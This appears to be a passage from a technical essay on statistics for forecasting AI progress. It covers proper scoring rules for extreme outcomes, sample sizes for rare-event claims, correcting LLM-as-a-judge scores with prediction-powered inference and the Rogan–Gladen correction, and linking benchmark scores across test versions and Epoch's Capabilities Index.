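*Should We Use Quantile-Mapping-Based Methods in a Climate Change Context?* (2025) applies this test to European temperature and rainfall under a high-emissions scenario. The "truth" was a simulation on a 0.11-degree grid, and the proxy was the same simulation averaged onto a 2-degree grid. The researchers fitted quantile mapping and several versions of another method, CDF-t, to data from 1981–2010. CDF-t estimates the target's future distribution from the predicted change, then maps the predictions to it. In the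 invented example, it would give a mean of 16 hours and a standard deviation of 4, the same as additive delta mapping.

The two methods performed similarly in the fitting period. In 2071–2100, quantile mapping had larger errors than CDF-t in the mean, the standard deviation and the extremes. The researchers conclude that quantile mapping is not appropriate under climate change.

That conclusion is stronger than the design supports. The proxy was a smoothed copy of the truth, so its trend was nearly right before correction, which favours any method that keeps the trend. The researchers note that real climate models have further errors that smoothing doesn't reproduce. Using a different climate model as the truth would be a harder test, because the two models' trends could differ.

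The experiment does show that two corrections can look alike on past data and diverge later. *Some Pitfalls in Statistical Downscaling of Future Climate* reports a similar result from model-as-truth tests. Statistical downscaling usually helped, but in certain circumstances it produced highly erroneous results that evaluation on historical data could not have predicted.

An AI forecaster could run a comparable test by treating a long, expensive evaluation as the truth and a short, cheap one as the proxy. She would fit the correction to older systems and check it on newer ones. She could also simulate companies where she sets the true savings herself. In one, the proxy would pick up half of every difference in savings, and in another it would miss only the effect of managers. She would learn which correction method works in each simulated company, but she still wouldn't know which of them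 is more like the real one.

### Scoring probability forecasts

With paired data, the analyst can score a whole forecast distribution against each outcome. A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a penalty. The rule is proper if a forecaster expects the lowest penalty when she states what she believes.

Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance. Under the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, her expected penalty is 0.09 if she says 10%, 0.10 if she says 0% and 0.13 if she says 30%. The score is proper, meaning that she minimizes her expected penalty by stating the probability she believes. If the penalty were the absolute difference, she would expect 0.18 for saying 10% and only 0.10 for saying 0%, so that rule is not proper.

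The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to quantities such as hours. It adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold *z*:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − *o*(*z*))² d*z*

Here *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below *z*, and *o*(*z*) is 1 if the outcome was at or below *z* and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecast gives a team a 50% chance of saving 10 hours, 40% of saving 20 and 10% of saving 30, and the team saves 20. Between 10 and 20 hours, *F* is 0.5 and *o* is 0. Between 20 and 30 hours, *F* is 0.9 and *o* is 1. The CRPS is 10 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.1² = 2.6 hours.

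The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the squared difference at each threshold by a weight. To focus on the upper tail, the analyst can give every threshold above some level a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0. With a level of 20 hours, the penalty in the example falls to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds* (2024) explains that this is equivalent to replacing every value below the level with the level itself and calculating the ordinary CRPS. The score still depends on the total probability the forecast puts below 20 hours, but no longer on how that probability is distributed.

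The table gives this tail penalty for three forecasts when the true chance of saving 30 hours is 10%.

| Forecast chance of saving 30 hours | Penalty if the team saves 10 or 20 hours | Penalty if the team saves 30 hours | Average penalty over all teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 10% (correct) | 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 90% | 8.1 | 0.1 | 7.3 |

The correct forecast has the lowest average score. The average must include teams that saved little, because the score penalizes the 90% forecast for its false alarms in those cases. Weather researchers now use the score to compare AI and conventional models, as *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) does for heavy rain.

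### Judging only the extremes that happened

If the analyst looked only at teams that saved 30 hours, the 90% forecast would seem by far the best. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem and measures it in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Forecasters could predict only a third of the variance. The ideal forecast used all the predictable information, the long-run forecast used none of it, and the "extremist" forecast was the ideal one shifted upwards by 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. Lower scores are better.

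| Forecast | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist forecast did worst overall but best on the largest outcomes. The threshold-weighted score ranked the forecasts correctly. When outcomes were highly predictable, the ideal forecast did best even on the extremes, so the misranking arises mainly when outcomes are very noisy.

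*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that selecting cases by outcome also makes extreme events seem under-predicted, even when the forecasts were well calibrated. Selecting by forecast avoids this. For example, an analyst can take every case where a forecaster gave at least a 20% chance of disaster and count how many disasters followed.

The public often chooses which forecasts to judge based on what happened. Lerch and colleagues cite the attention given after the 2008 financial crisis to economists who had predicted it. The same could happen after a serious AI accident, when people who had always predicted one would look more skilled than people who had given it a realistic 5% chance.

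### What tail scores can miss

A proper score can still be a weak test of the tail. Suppose next year's savings have a mean of 16 hours and a standard deviation of 4, as variance scaling predicts. Variance scaling gives a chance of saving more than 25 hours that is about 3,600 times higher than a mean shift gives, yet the expected weighted penalty for thresholds above 25 hours is 0.0168 for variance scaling and 0.0169 for the mean shift. The ordinary CRPS separates them better, at 2.26 and 2.44 hours, because the mean shift's spread is wrong everywhere, not only in the tail.

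Lerch and colleagues also found that weighting a score towards the tail generally gave no advantage in distinguishing a normal distribution from a heavier-tailed one. The unweighted logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast for giving low probability to what happened, often detected the difference more reliably. Weighted scores are useful for measuring performance on extremes, but they don't add information that the sample lacks.

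Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove more generally that two distributions can have almost the same expected score and arbitrarily different tails. Suppose each team has a 1 in a billion chance of saving more than 40 hours. If one team in a million instead has a 10% chance, the overall chance rises to about 1 in 10 million, but the expected score hardly changes.

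*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) replies that the same argument applies to ordinary properties such as the variance, which a tiny group of extreme cases can also change. Scores can't test forecasts for a part of the distribution that the data don't reach. A sample of 1,000 teams would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of including anyone from the special group, so the analyst has to assume how the tail continues.

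*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) recommends two checks above a high threshold. The first compares how often outcomes pass the threshold with the forecast probability of passing it. The second compares how far outcomes exceed the threshold with the forecast distribution of those excesses. Under variance scaling, 1.2% of teams should save more than 25 hours, which the first check tests, and half of those should save more than 26, which the second tests. A forecast can pass one check and fail the other. For example, if it makes every probability above 25 hours ten times too small, it fails the first check but passes the second, because the excesses still have the right distribution.

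### How many cases a 1-in-100 claim needs

Suppose a forecaster claims that 1 team in 100 will save more than 25 hours, and an analyst measures 100 teams. If one team saves that much, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. If ten of 1,000 teams do, it runs from 0.5% to 1.8%.

The number of cases she needs depends on the size of the error she wants to detect. The table assumes independent teams, a one-sided test with a 5% risk of rejecting a correct claim, and an 80% chance of detecting the error.

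| True share | Teams needed to reject "1 in 100" |
|---|---|
| 5 in 100 | about 110 |
| 2 in 100 | about 900 |
| 1 in 200 | about 2,000 |

With 900 teams, for example, she would expect nine to pass the mark if the claim were right, and would reject the claim if 15 or more did.

A safety claim is often that an event happens in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent cases would be 0.99^*n*, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. The analyst therefore needs 299 cases with no events to support the claim with 95% confidence. If one event occurs, she needs 473 cases in total, and if two occur, she needs 628.

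Testing claims about rarer events takes proportionally more cases, so a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 cases without an event. Cases that aren't independent provide less evidence. Thirty teams under one manager may all pass the mark together, and 900 teams that use the same AI system are only one case for testing whether the correction carries over to the next system.

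## Correcting many proxy labels with a few measured ones

Developers often need scores for more AI outputs than people have time to read. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using large language models as judges because human ratings are slow and costly. In a typical evaluation, a judge scores thousands of outputs and people also score a few hundred of them. Analysts can use those few hundred as a paired calibration sample to correct the judge's average and calculate how uncertain the result is.

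### Prediction-powered inference

In an invented example, a judge passes 70% of 10,000 outputs, and people grade a random 200 of them. The judge passes 34 outputs that people fail and fails 10 that people pass, so its pass rate on these 200 is 12 points too high. Subtracting 12 points from 70% gives a corrected pass rate of 58%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) named this method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (PPI). If an error is the judge's mark minus the human mark, the formula is:

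corrected average = (judge's average on all *N* outputs) − (average error on the *n* human-marked outputs)

This is a mean shift, and survey statisticians already knew it as the difference estimator. Its standard error is

√(*s*²/*n* + *v*²/*N*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the judge's errors and *v* is the standard deviation of its marks. In the example, *s* is about 0.45, so the 200 human-marked outputs contribute 0.45/√200, or 3.2 points. The 10,000 judge marks contribute only 0.5 points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 58% give or take about 6 points, and a million judge marks would hardly narrow it.

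Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a version of this correction for quantiles. It corrects the share of the judge's values below each threshold by the error in that share on the human-marked cases. Like any correction fitted to 200 cases, it is imprecise in the far tail.

### When the judge's marks help

Suppose people passed 61% of the 200 outputs and the judge passed 73% of them. The judge passed only 70% of the full set, so the 200 were probably slightly easier than average. PPI therefore lowers the estimate from 61% to 58%.

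Plain PPI helps only if the judge's errors vary less than the human marks do. If the judge in the example disagreed with people on more than about a quarter of the outputs, with the same 12-point bias, the analyst would get a narrower interval by ignoring it. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by giving the judge's marks a weight λ:

corrected average = human average + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the human-marked outputs)

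A weight of 0 leaves out the judge's marks, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. The best weight is close to the slope from regressing human marks on judge marks, which is about 0.57 here. The last column of the table shows how many human marks would give the same precision without a judge.

| Method | Pass rate | 95% margin (points) | Equivalent human marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | 0.9, ignoring bias | – |
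| Human marks alone | 61% | 6.8 | 200 |
| PPI | 58% | 6.3 | about 230 |
| PPI++ | 59% | 5.8 | about 275 |

The 10,000 judge marks add only as much precision as 30 to 75 extra human marks would. With unlimited judge marks, PPI++ multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between judge and human marks. A correlation of 0.5 therefore gives the same precision as having a third more human marks, 0.7 the same as having about twice as many, and 0.9 the same as having about five times as many.

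Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no such correction can cut the number of human marks needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging. This often applies to the newest AI models, since no stronger judge exists. In their experiments, the reduction was even smaller.

*PPI++* claims that its intervals "always improve" on those from human marks alone, but the proof applies to large samples. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show that the method can do worse in small samples because it has to estimate λ from the same few human marks. If the marks follow a normal distribution, the method beats human marks alone only when the correlation exceeds 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.07 for 200 human marks and 0.24 for 20. Mani, Xu and colleagues also tested the method on protein structure predictions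 from the AI system AlphaFold, which had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values. With 20 true values, the method's intervals contained the real average only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the true values alone.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for the number of human marks a study needs, and warns that treating judge marks as human ones makes planned samples too small. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) suggests using only some of the judge's marks. Its judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with 68% of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict when the judge and the voters would agree, and used it to filter the judge's marks.

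### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published another correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It requires the judge's sensitivity, the share of true failures that it flags, and its specificity, the share of good outputs that it leaves unflagged. The flagged outputs are a mixture of real failures and false alarms:

flag rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

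Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses.

Suppose a judge flags 2% of 10,000 outputs and catches 80% of true failures. If its specificity is 99%, the true failure rate is 0.01/0.79, or about 1.3%. Of the 200 flags, about 101 are real failures and 99 are false alarms. If its specificity is instead 98%, the judge would flag 200 outputs even if all 10,000 were good, so the corrected rate is zero. The table shows the corrected rate for other values.

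| Specificity | Sensitivity 60% | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 2.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| 98.5% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 98% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One point of specificity matters more than 35 points of sensitivity, so the estimated rate of a rare event depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. People have to check many good outputs to measure the false-alarm rate well. If they checked 200 and found two false alarms, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.1% to 3.6%, and the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to 2.4%. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within a quarter of a percentage point would take about 6,000 good outputs.

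PPI has the same difficulty. With 200 randomly chosen human-marked outputs, it would give a failure rate of about 1.3%, plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. It would be better to have humans check the 200 outputs the judge flagged. If 101 were real failures and the judge caught 80% of all failures, the total would be about 126 of the 10,000 outputs, or 1.3%. The analyst wouldn't need to know the judge's specificity, but she would still need to estimate how many failures it missed. Failures too rare to appear among the 10,000 outputs require other methods.

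A correction can depend heavily on a few labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI classifier to find similar items in different reviewers' reports on scientific papers. In a human-labelled sample, the classifier recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs. The researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs and set the corrected share of similar pairs to zero wherever the classifier matched fewer than 3.2%. That cut-off comes from the three false matches, which are compatible with a true false-match rate of anywhere from 0.7% to 9%. The paper's confidence intervals include this uncertainty.

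*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether titles recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the estimate of the judge's specificity came from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

### Tests on language-model judges

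*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan–Gladen correction to AI judges and derives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The judge in the paper's simulation had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. It would give an AI model with a true accuracy of 50% a score of 60%, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% a score of 84%. A forecaster who relied on the raw scores would see a gain of 24 percentage points instead of 40.

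The simulation used 1,000 test answers and 200 human-marked ones. The uncorrected 95% intervals almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

Lee and colleagues then used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs for six models, and the researchers used 10% of the human votes for calibration. The correction reduced the average bias for all six models. Its intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

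They also compared the correction with averaging the same number of human votes. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected estimate to be more precise, even when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was already good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

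This threshold applies to the Rogan–Gladen correction. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that plain PPI has a smaller variance than this correction in large samples if the calibration sample is chosen at random, unless the judge is perfect. They tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. In each of 1,000 random splits, they used 10% of the votes for calibration and computed intervals meant to contain the true win rate 90% of the time.

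| Method | How often the interval contained the true win rate | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0% to nearly 100% | – |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 |
| PPI | slightly over 90% | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ | about 90% | 27 to 30 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals covered most of the possible range because the judges were weak. *J* was between 0.14 and 0.46, and dividing by a small *J* magnifies every error. PPI++ did best, but the usual formula would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so these judges seem to have added nothing useful.

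*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes another way to use a weak judge. The method estimates an AI model's failure rate by maximum likelihood while restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. This could help if the analyst has independent evidence about the false-alarm rate, but a wrong range would introduce a new bias.

### Human marks that are not a random sample

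Plain PPI and PPI++ assume that the human-marked outputs are a random sample of all outputs. Analysts may instead select many failures to study the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge passes 92% of good outputs and 40% of bad ones. If 58% of all outputs are good, it passes 70% of them, which is 12 points too high. In a sample where three-quarters of the outputs are bad, its pass rate would be 28 points too high. PPI would subtract those 28 points from 70% and give a corrected rate of 42% instead of 58%.

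The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 58%, because it measures the judge's error rates on good and bad outputs separately. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this advantage on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. As the share of wins in the calibration sample varied from 30% to 70%, the average Rogan–Gladen error stayed below 0.7 points. The paper's own method, which calibrates the judge's continuous scores, was wrong by up to 14 points in either direction, though it was more precise when the calibration sample was representative. On code, where *J* was only 0.05, the Rogan–Gladen correction was too unstable to use.

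Selecting cases can also change the error rates. If the analyst picked unusually deceptive failures and the judge passed 50% of those, but 40% of all failures, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give 48%. A random sample avoids both problems. If the analyst wants extra failures, she can select them with known probabilities and weight the results accordingly.

The human marks also have to be independent of the judge. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict on its labelling form, and acknowledges that this pulls people's answers towards the verdict. Such marks make the judge look more accurate than it is, so the correction will be too small.

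### Errors that differ between AI systems

A judge's error rates can depend on which AI model wrote the answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family, and underrated more accurate ones. A judge tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. A forecaster who used one old judge for several generations of models would therefore tend to underestimate progress.

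Correcting every model with the same error rates doesn't solve this. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on maths and biology questions with known answers. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Estimate | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge alone | −4.6 | −12.7 |
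| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate calibration samples | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was better than Qwen, but the judge scored it well behind, and the shared correction made the error much larger. A shared correction uses the same error rates for both models, so the Rogan–Gladen formula divides the raw difference by *J* and can never reverse a wrong ranking as long as *J* is positive. Here, dividing by the judge's *J* on Qwen's answers, 0.38, turned a raw difference of −12.7 into about −33. On Gemma's answers *J* was only 0.09, so the judge's labels barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

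Using separate error rates removed most of the bias in biology, but the 95% interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ identified the correct winner but overestimated its lead, and its interval of +6 to +24 points did not contain the true difference.

Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each model and the difference between the two values. In biology, this difference was clearly not zero, which would have given an analyst reason to avoid a shared correction. In maths, its confidence interval included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a confident lead for Qwen when the models were almost equal. An interval that includes zero is therefore not enough to justify a shared correction, particularly when two models are close. Separate calibration samples are safer but double the number of human marks.

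A judge model is not always biased towards models from its own company. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge came from the same company as one of the four models it checked, and its net bias was −4.1 points for that model and −3.9 for the others.

Analysts sometimes try to correct directly for a judge's known preference, such as a liking for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that this helps only if the reference ranking doesn't share the preference. On Nectar, a set of questions with seven answers each, the reference ranking also favoured detail. After correcting for length, the method recovered 52% of the top two answers, down from 58%.

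## Linking scores across AI benchmarks and versions

Forecasts of AI progress over several years rely on proxies that change during that time. Test developers fix faulty questions, and they replace a test with a harder one when most new systems score near 100%. Epoch AI points out that a benchmark can only compare systems in the middle of its range, because good and extremely good systems both score near 100%. A long trend therefore combines scores from several tests, and the analyst has to link them by converting them to a common scale.

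### A new version of METR's test

In January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon measurements with version 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. METR's comparison gives time horizons under both versions for seven systems.

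| System | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

From the later GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon grew 16-fold under version 1.0 and 59-fold under version 1.1. An analyst who took GPT-4's value from version 1.0 and GPT-5's from version 1.1 would get 25-fold growth, which is wrong under either version.

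### The link equation

A simple link has the form

*g*(new score) = *a* + *b* × *g*(old score)

where *g* is the scale on which the analyst compares the tests, such as the raw score or its logarithm. She estimates the intercept *a* and the slope *b* from systems that have taken both tests. If the slope is 1, the link is a mean shift on that scale, and the distances between systems stay the same. Any other slope rescales progress. On a logarithmic scale, a slope of *b* turns a tenfold rise into a rise of 10^*b*.

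In a single-author preprint from August 2026, Costa estimated a slope of 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390) for seven systems measured under both versions of METR's test. At that slope, a tenfold rise under version 1.0 would be about 16-fold under version 1.1, with the confidence interval giving a range of about 10-fold to 25-fold.

A least-squares fit to the table above gives a somewhat steeper slope of 1.26, with an interval of 1.08 to 1.45, so a tenfold rise in the old scores corresponds to an 18-fold rise in the new ones. Costa used the values on METR's website in August, so revisions since January may explain the difference. Costa's method also treats the old scores as free of error, which tends to make the slope too shallow. The effect is small here, because the correlation between the two sets of logarithms is 0.99, and variance scaling gives a similar slope of 1.27.

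The rescaling depends heavily on the two versions of GPT-4, the only systems with time horizons below 50 minutes. The slope for the other five systems is 1.03, with an interval of 0.59 to 1.47. The data show that the new version widened the gap between GPT-4 and later systems, but not that it widens the gaps among recent systems. A forecaster who applies a slope of 1.2 to systems beyond Claude Opus 4.5 is extrapolating from a difference at the low end of the scale.

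The change of version also shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time for systems released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. The ratio of 1.26 is what a link with that slope would produce. Over two years, a doubling time of 165 days gives 21-fold growth, and 131 days gives 48-fold.

The doubling time for the whole series since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR did not remeasure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it joined their old values to the new ones for later systems. GPT-4's lower value makes the series flatter before GPT-4 and steeper after it, and METR notes that the new series looks slightly less linear. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from joining two versions without a link. Version 1.0 may also have understated recent growth. METR considers the new task set an improvement, but thinks it probably draws on a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

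### The slope depends on the scale

Costa also linked MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to its harder successor MMLU-Pro, using six systems with scores on both. The slope depended on how Costa expressed the scores.

| Scale | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit (logarithm of the odds) | 0.98 |
| Probit (based on the normal curve) | 1.04 |
| Raw score | 1.31 |
| Logarithm of the score | 1.98 |

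Whether a new test appears to magnify progress can depend on the scale used to compare scores. Suppose a new system scores 90% on the old test, up from 80%, and 77% on the new test, up from 60%. The raw gain is 17 points on the new test and 10 on the old one, so the slope is 1.7. On a logarithmic scale, the slope is 2.1. But the odds of a right answer rise by a factor of about 2.25 on both tests, so the logit slope is about 1.

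Logit and probit scales suit scores between 0 and 100%, but Costa notes that this doesn't make either the only correct choice. MMLU-Pro has different questions and answer options from MMLU and requires more reasoning. A change in slope could mean the new test measures something else, in which case no formula can convert one score exactly into the other.

Six or seven systems are too few to estimate the slope precisely. Costa calculates that the slope had to differ from 1 by about 0.25 for each link to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference of 0.10 would take roughly 23 to 31 systems scored on both tests, assuming similar noise and spread of scores. For the logit slope of 0.98, the chance of detection was 6%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. The link between MMLU and MMLU-Pro is therefore compatible with a mean shift on the logit scale, but the slope's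 confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 1.16. A tenfold rise in the odds on MMLU could correspond to anything from a 6-fold to a 14-fold rise on MMLU-Pro.

Costa recommends planning for links between test versions by choosing a panel of systems that covers the old version's range and running them all on both versions. Spreading the systems across that range can reduce the number needed.

### Forecasts near a ceiling

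Links that agree within the calibration sample can diverge as scores approach 100%. Suppose one system scores 50% on an old test and 20% on a new one, and a better system scores 80% and 50%. The analyst fits a linear link, a log link and a logistic link (on the logit scale), all of which pass through both points. At an old score of 65%, the three links predict new scores of 35%, 33% and 32%. The table shows their predictions for better systems.

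| Old test | New test, linear link | New test, log link | New test, logistic link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 63% | 69% |
| 95% | 65% | 70% | 83% |
| 99% | 69% | 76% | 96% |

For a system that scores 99% on the old test, the predicted failure rate on the new test is 31% under the linear link and 4% under the logistic one. The linear and log links also imply that a perfect score on the old test corresponds to only 70% and 77% on the new one, respectively, and they cannot represent further progress once a system reaches that perfect score.

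The logistic link keeps predicted scores from exceeding 100%, but it magnifies small errors near the ceiling. If the system's true score on the old test were 98% instead of 99%, its predicted failure rate on the new test would be 7.5% instead of 4%. On a test with a few hundred questions, a one-point difference can easily be due to chance.

The ceiling may also be below 100%. Suppose 5% of the old test's questions have wrong answer keys, so that a perfect system would score 95%. A system that scores 94% is almost at the ceiling. A logistic link with a ceiling of 95%, fitted to the same two systems, predicts that that system will score 93% on the new test, while a link with a ceiling of 100% predicts 80%. Before using a link for high scores, an analyst should find out how many of the old test's questions are faulty.

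### Epoch's Capabilities Index

With many benchmarks, an analyst can link them all at once. Epoch AI does this in its Capabilities Index (ECI), building on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. The method is similar to item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. It assumes that each system has a single underlying ability *C*, and that each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The expected score is

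score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A system scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The last two rows of the table extend Epoch's comparison with the same formula.

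| Index score | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99.4% |

ARC-AGI separates systems well between 140 and 150, where its expected score rises by 47 points. Its expected score rises by only 4 points between 160 and 170, where WeirdML gives more information.

The formula implies that the log-odds of scores on any two benchmarks are linearly related, with a slope equal to the ratio of the benchmarks' own slopes. For ARC-AGI and WeirdML, that ratio is 0.21/0.08, or about 2.6, so doubling the odds on WeirdML corresponds to multiplying the odds on ARC-AGI by about six.

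Two systems can be compared without having taken the same benchmark, as long as other systems connect them. If A and B took an old test and B and C took a new one, B's scores can be used to place A and C on the same scale. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

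The scores alone don't determine the scale of ability. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one index point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index as linear, so a 10-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But the index need not be linear in other quantities. At launch, a 5-point rise corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a 20-point rise would correspond to roughly a 16-fold increase. An old system's index value can also change, because Epoch AI refits all the scores together when new ones arrive.

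Small differences in the index may mean little. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 149.9, with an uncertainty range of 146.6 to 152.6. At 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, the top of that range corresponds to a horizon more than twice as long as the bottom does.

### How far the index depends on its assumptions

The claim that equal steps in the index are equally large depends on the logistic curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line clipped at 0% and 100%. It fitted about equally well, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve, and the two performed similarly in cross-validation.

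Near a ceiling, however, linear and logistic fits can give very different forecasts. A straight line that matches ARC-AGI's logistic curve at its midpoint reaches 100% at an index score of 155. The logistic curve gives 88% there and doesn't reach 99% until about 167. The data barely distinguish the two shapes, but a forecaster estimating when systems will stop failing would get answers about 12 index points apart.

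Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few systems score well on them, so most of the data lie on the flat lower part of the curve. The link is therefore least certain for the hard benchmarks that forecasters need most.

Giving each model a single ability score is also a simplification. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored better than its estimated ability implied, while several Claude models scored worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests reasoning about images. If developers improve coding faster than other skills, an index built from a broad mix of benchmarks will understate progress in coding, and one built mostly from coding tests will overstate general progress.

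The average trend was fairly stable. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best systems gained 0.55 units of ability a year on their paper's scale, which differs from the ECI's. When they randomly left out some of the benchmarks 100 times, the median estimate was 0.54, and 95% of estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Including data from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42. They also looked for signs that developers had tuned their models to well-known tests. Ability was 0.12 units higher, or about a fifth of a year's progress, on benchmarks whose results developers had published than on others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

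Converting ability to a time horizon magnifies the uncertainty. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

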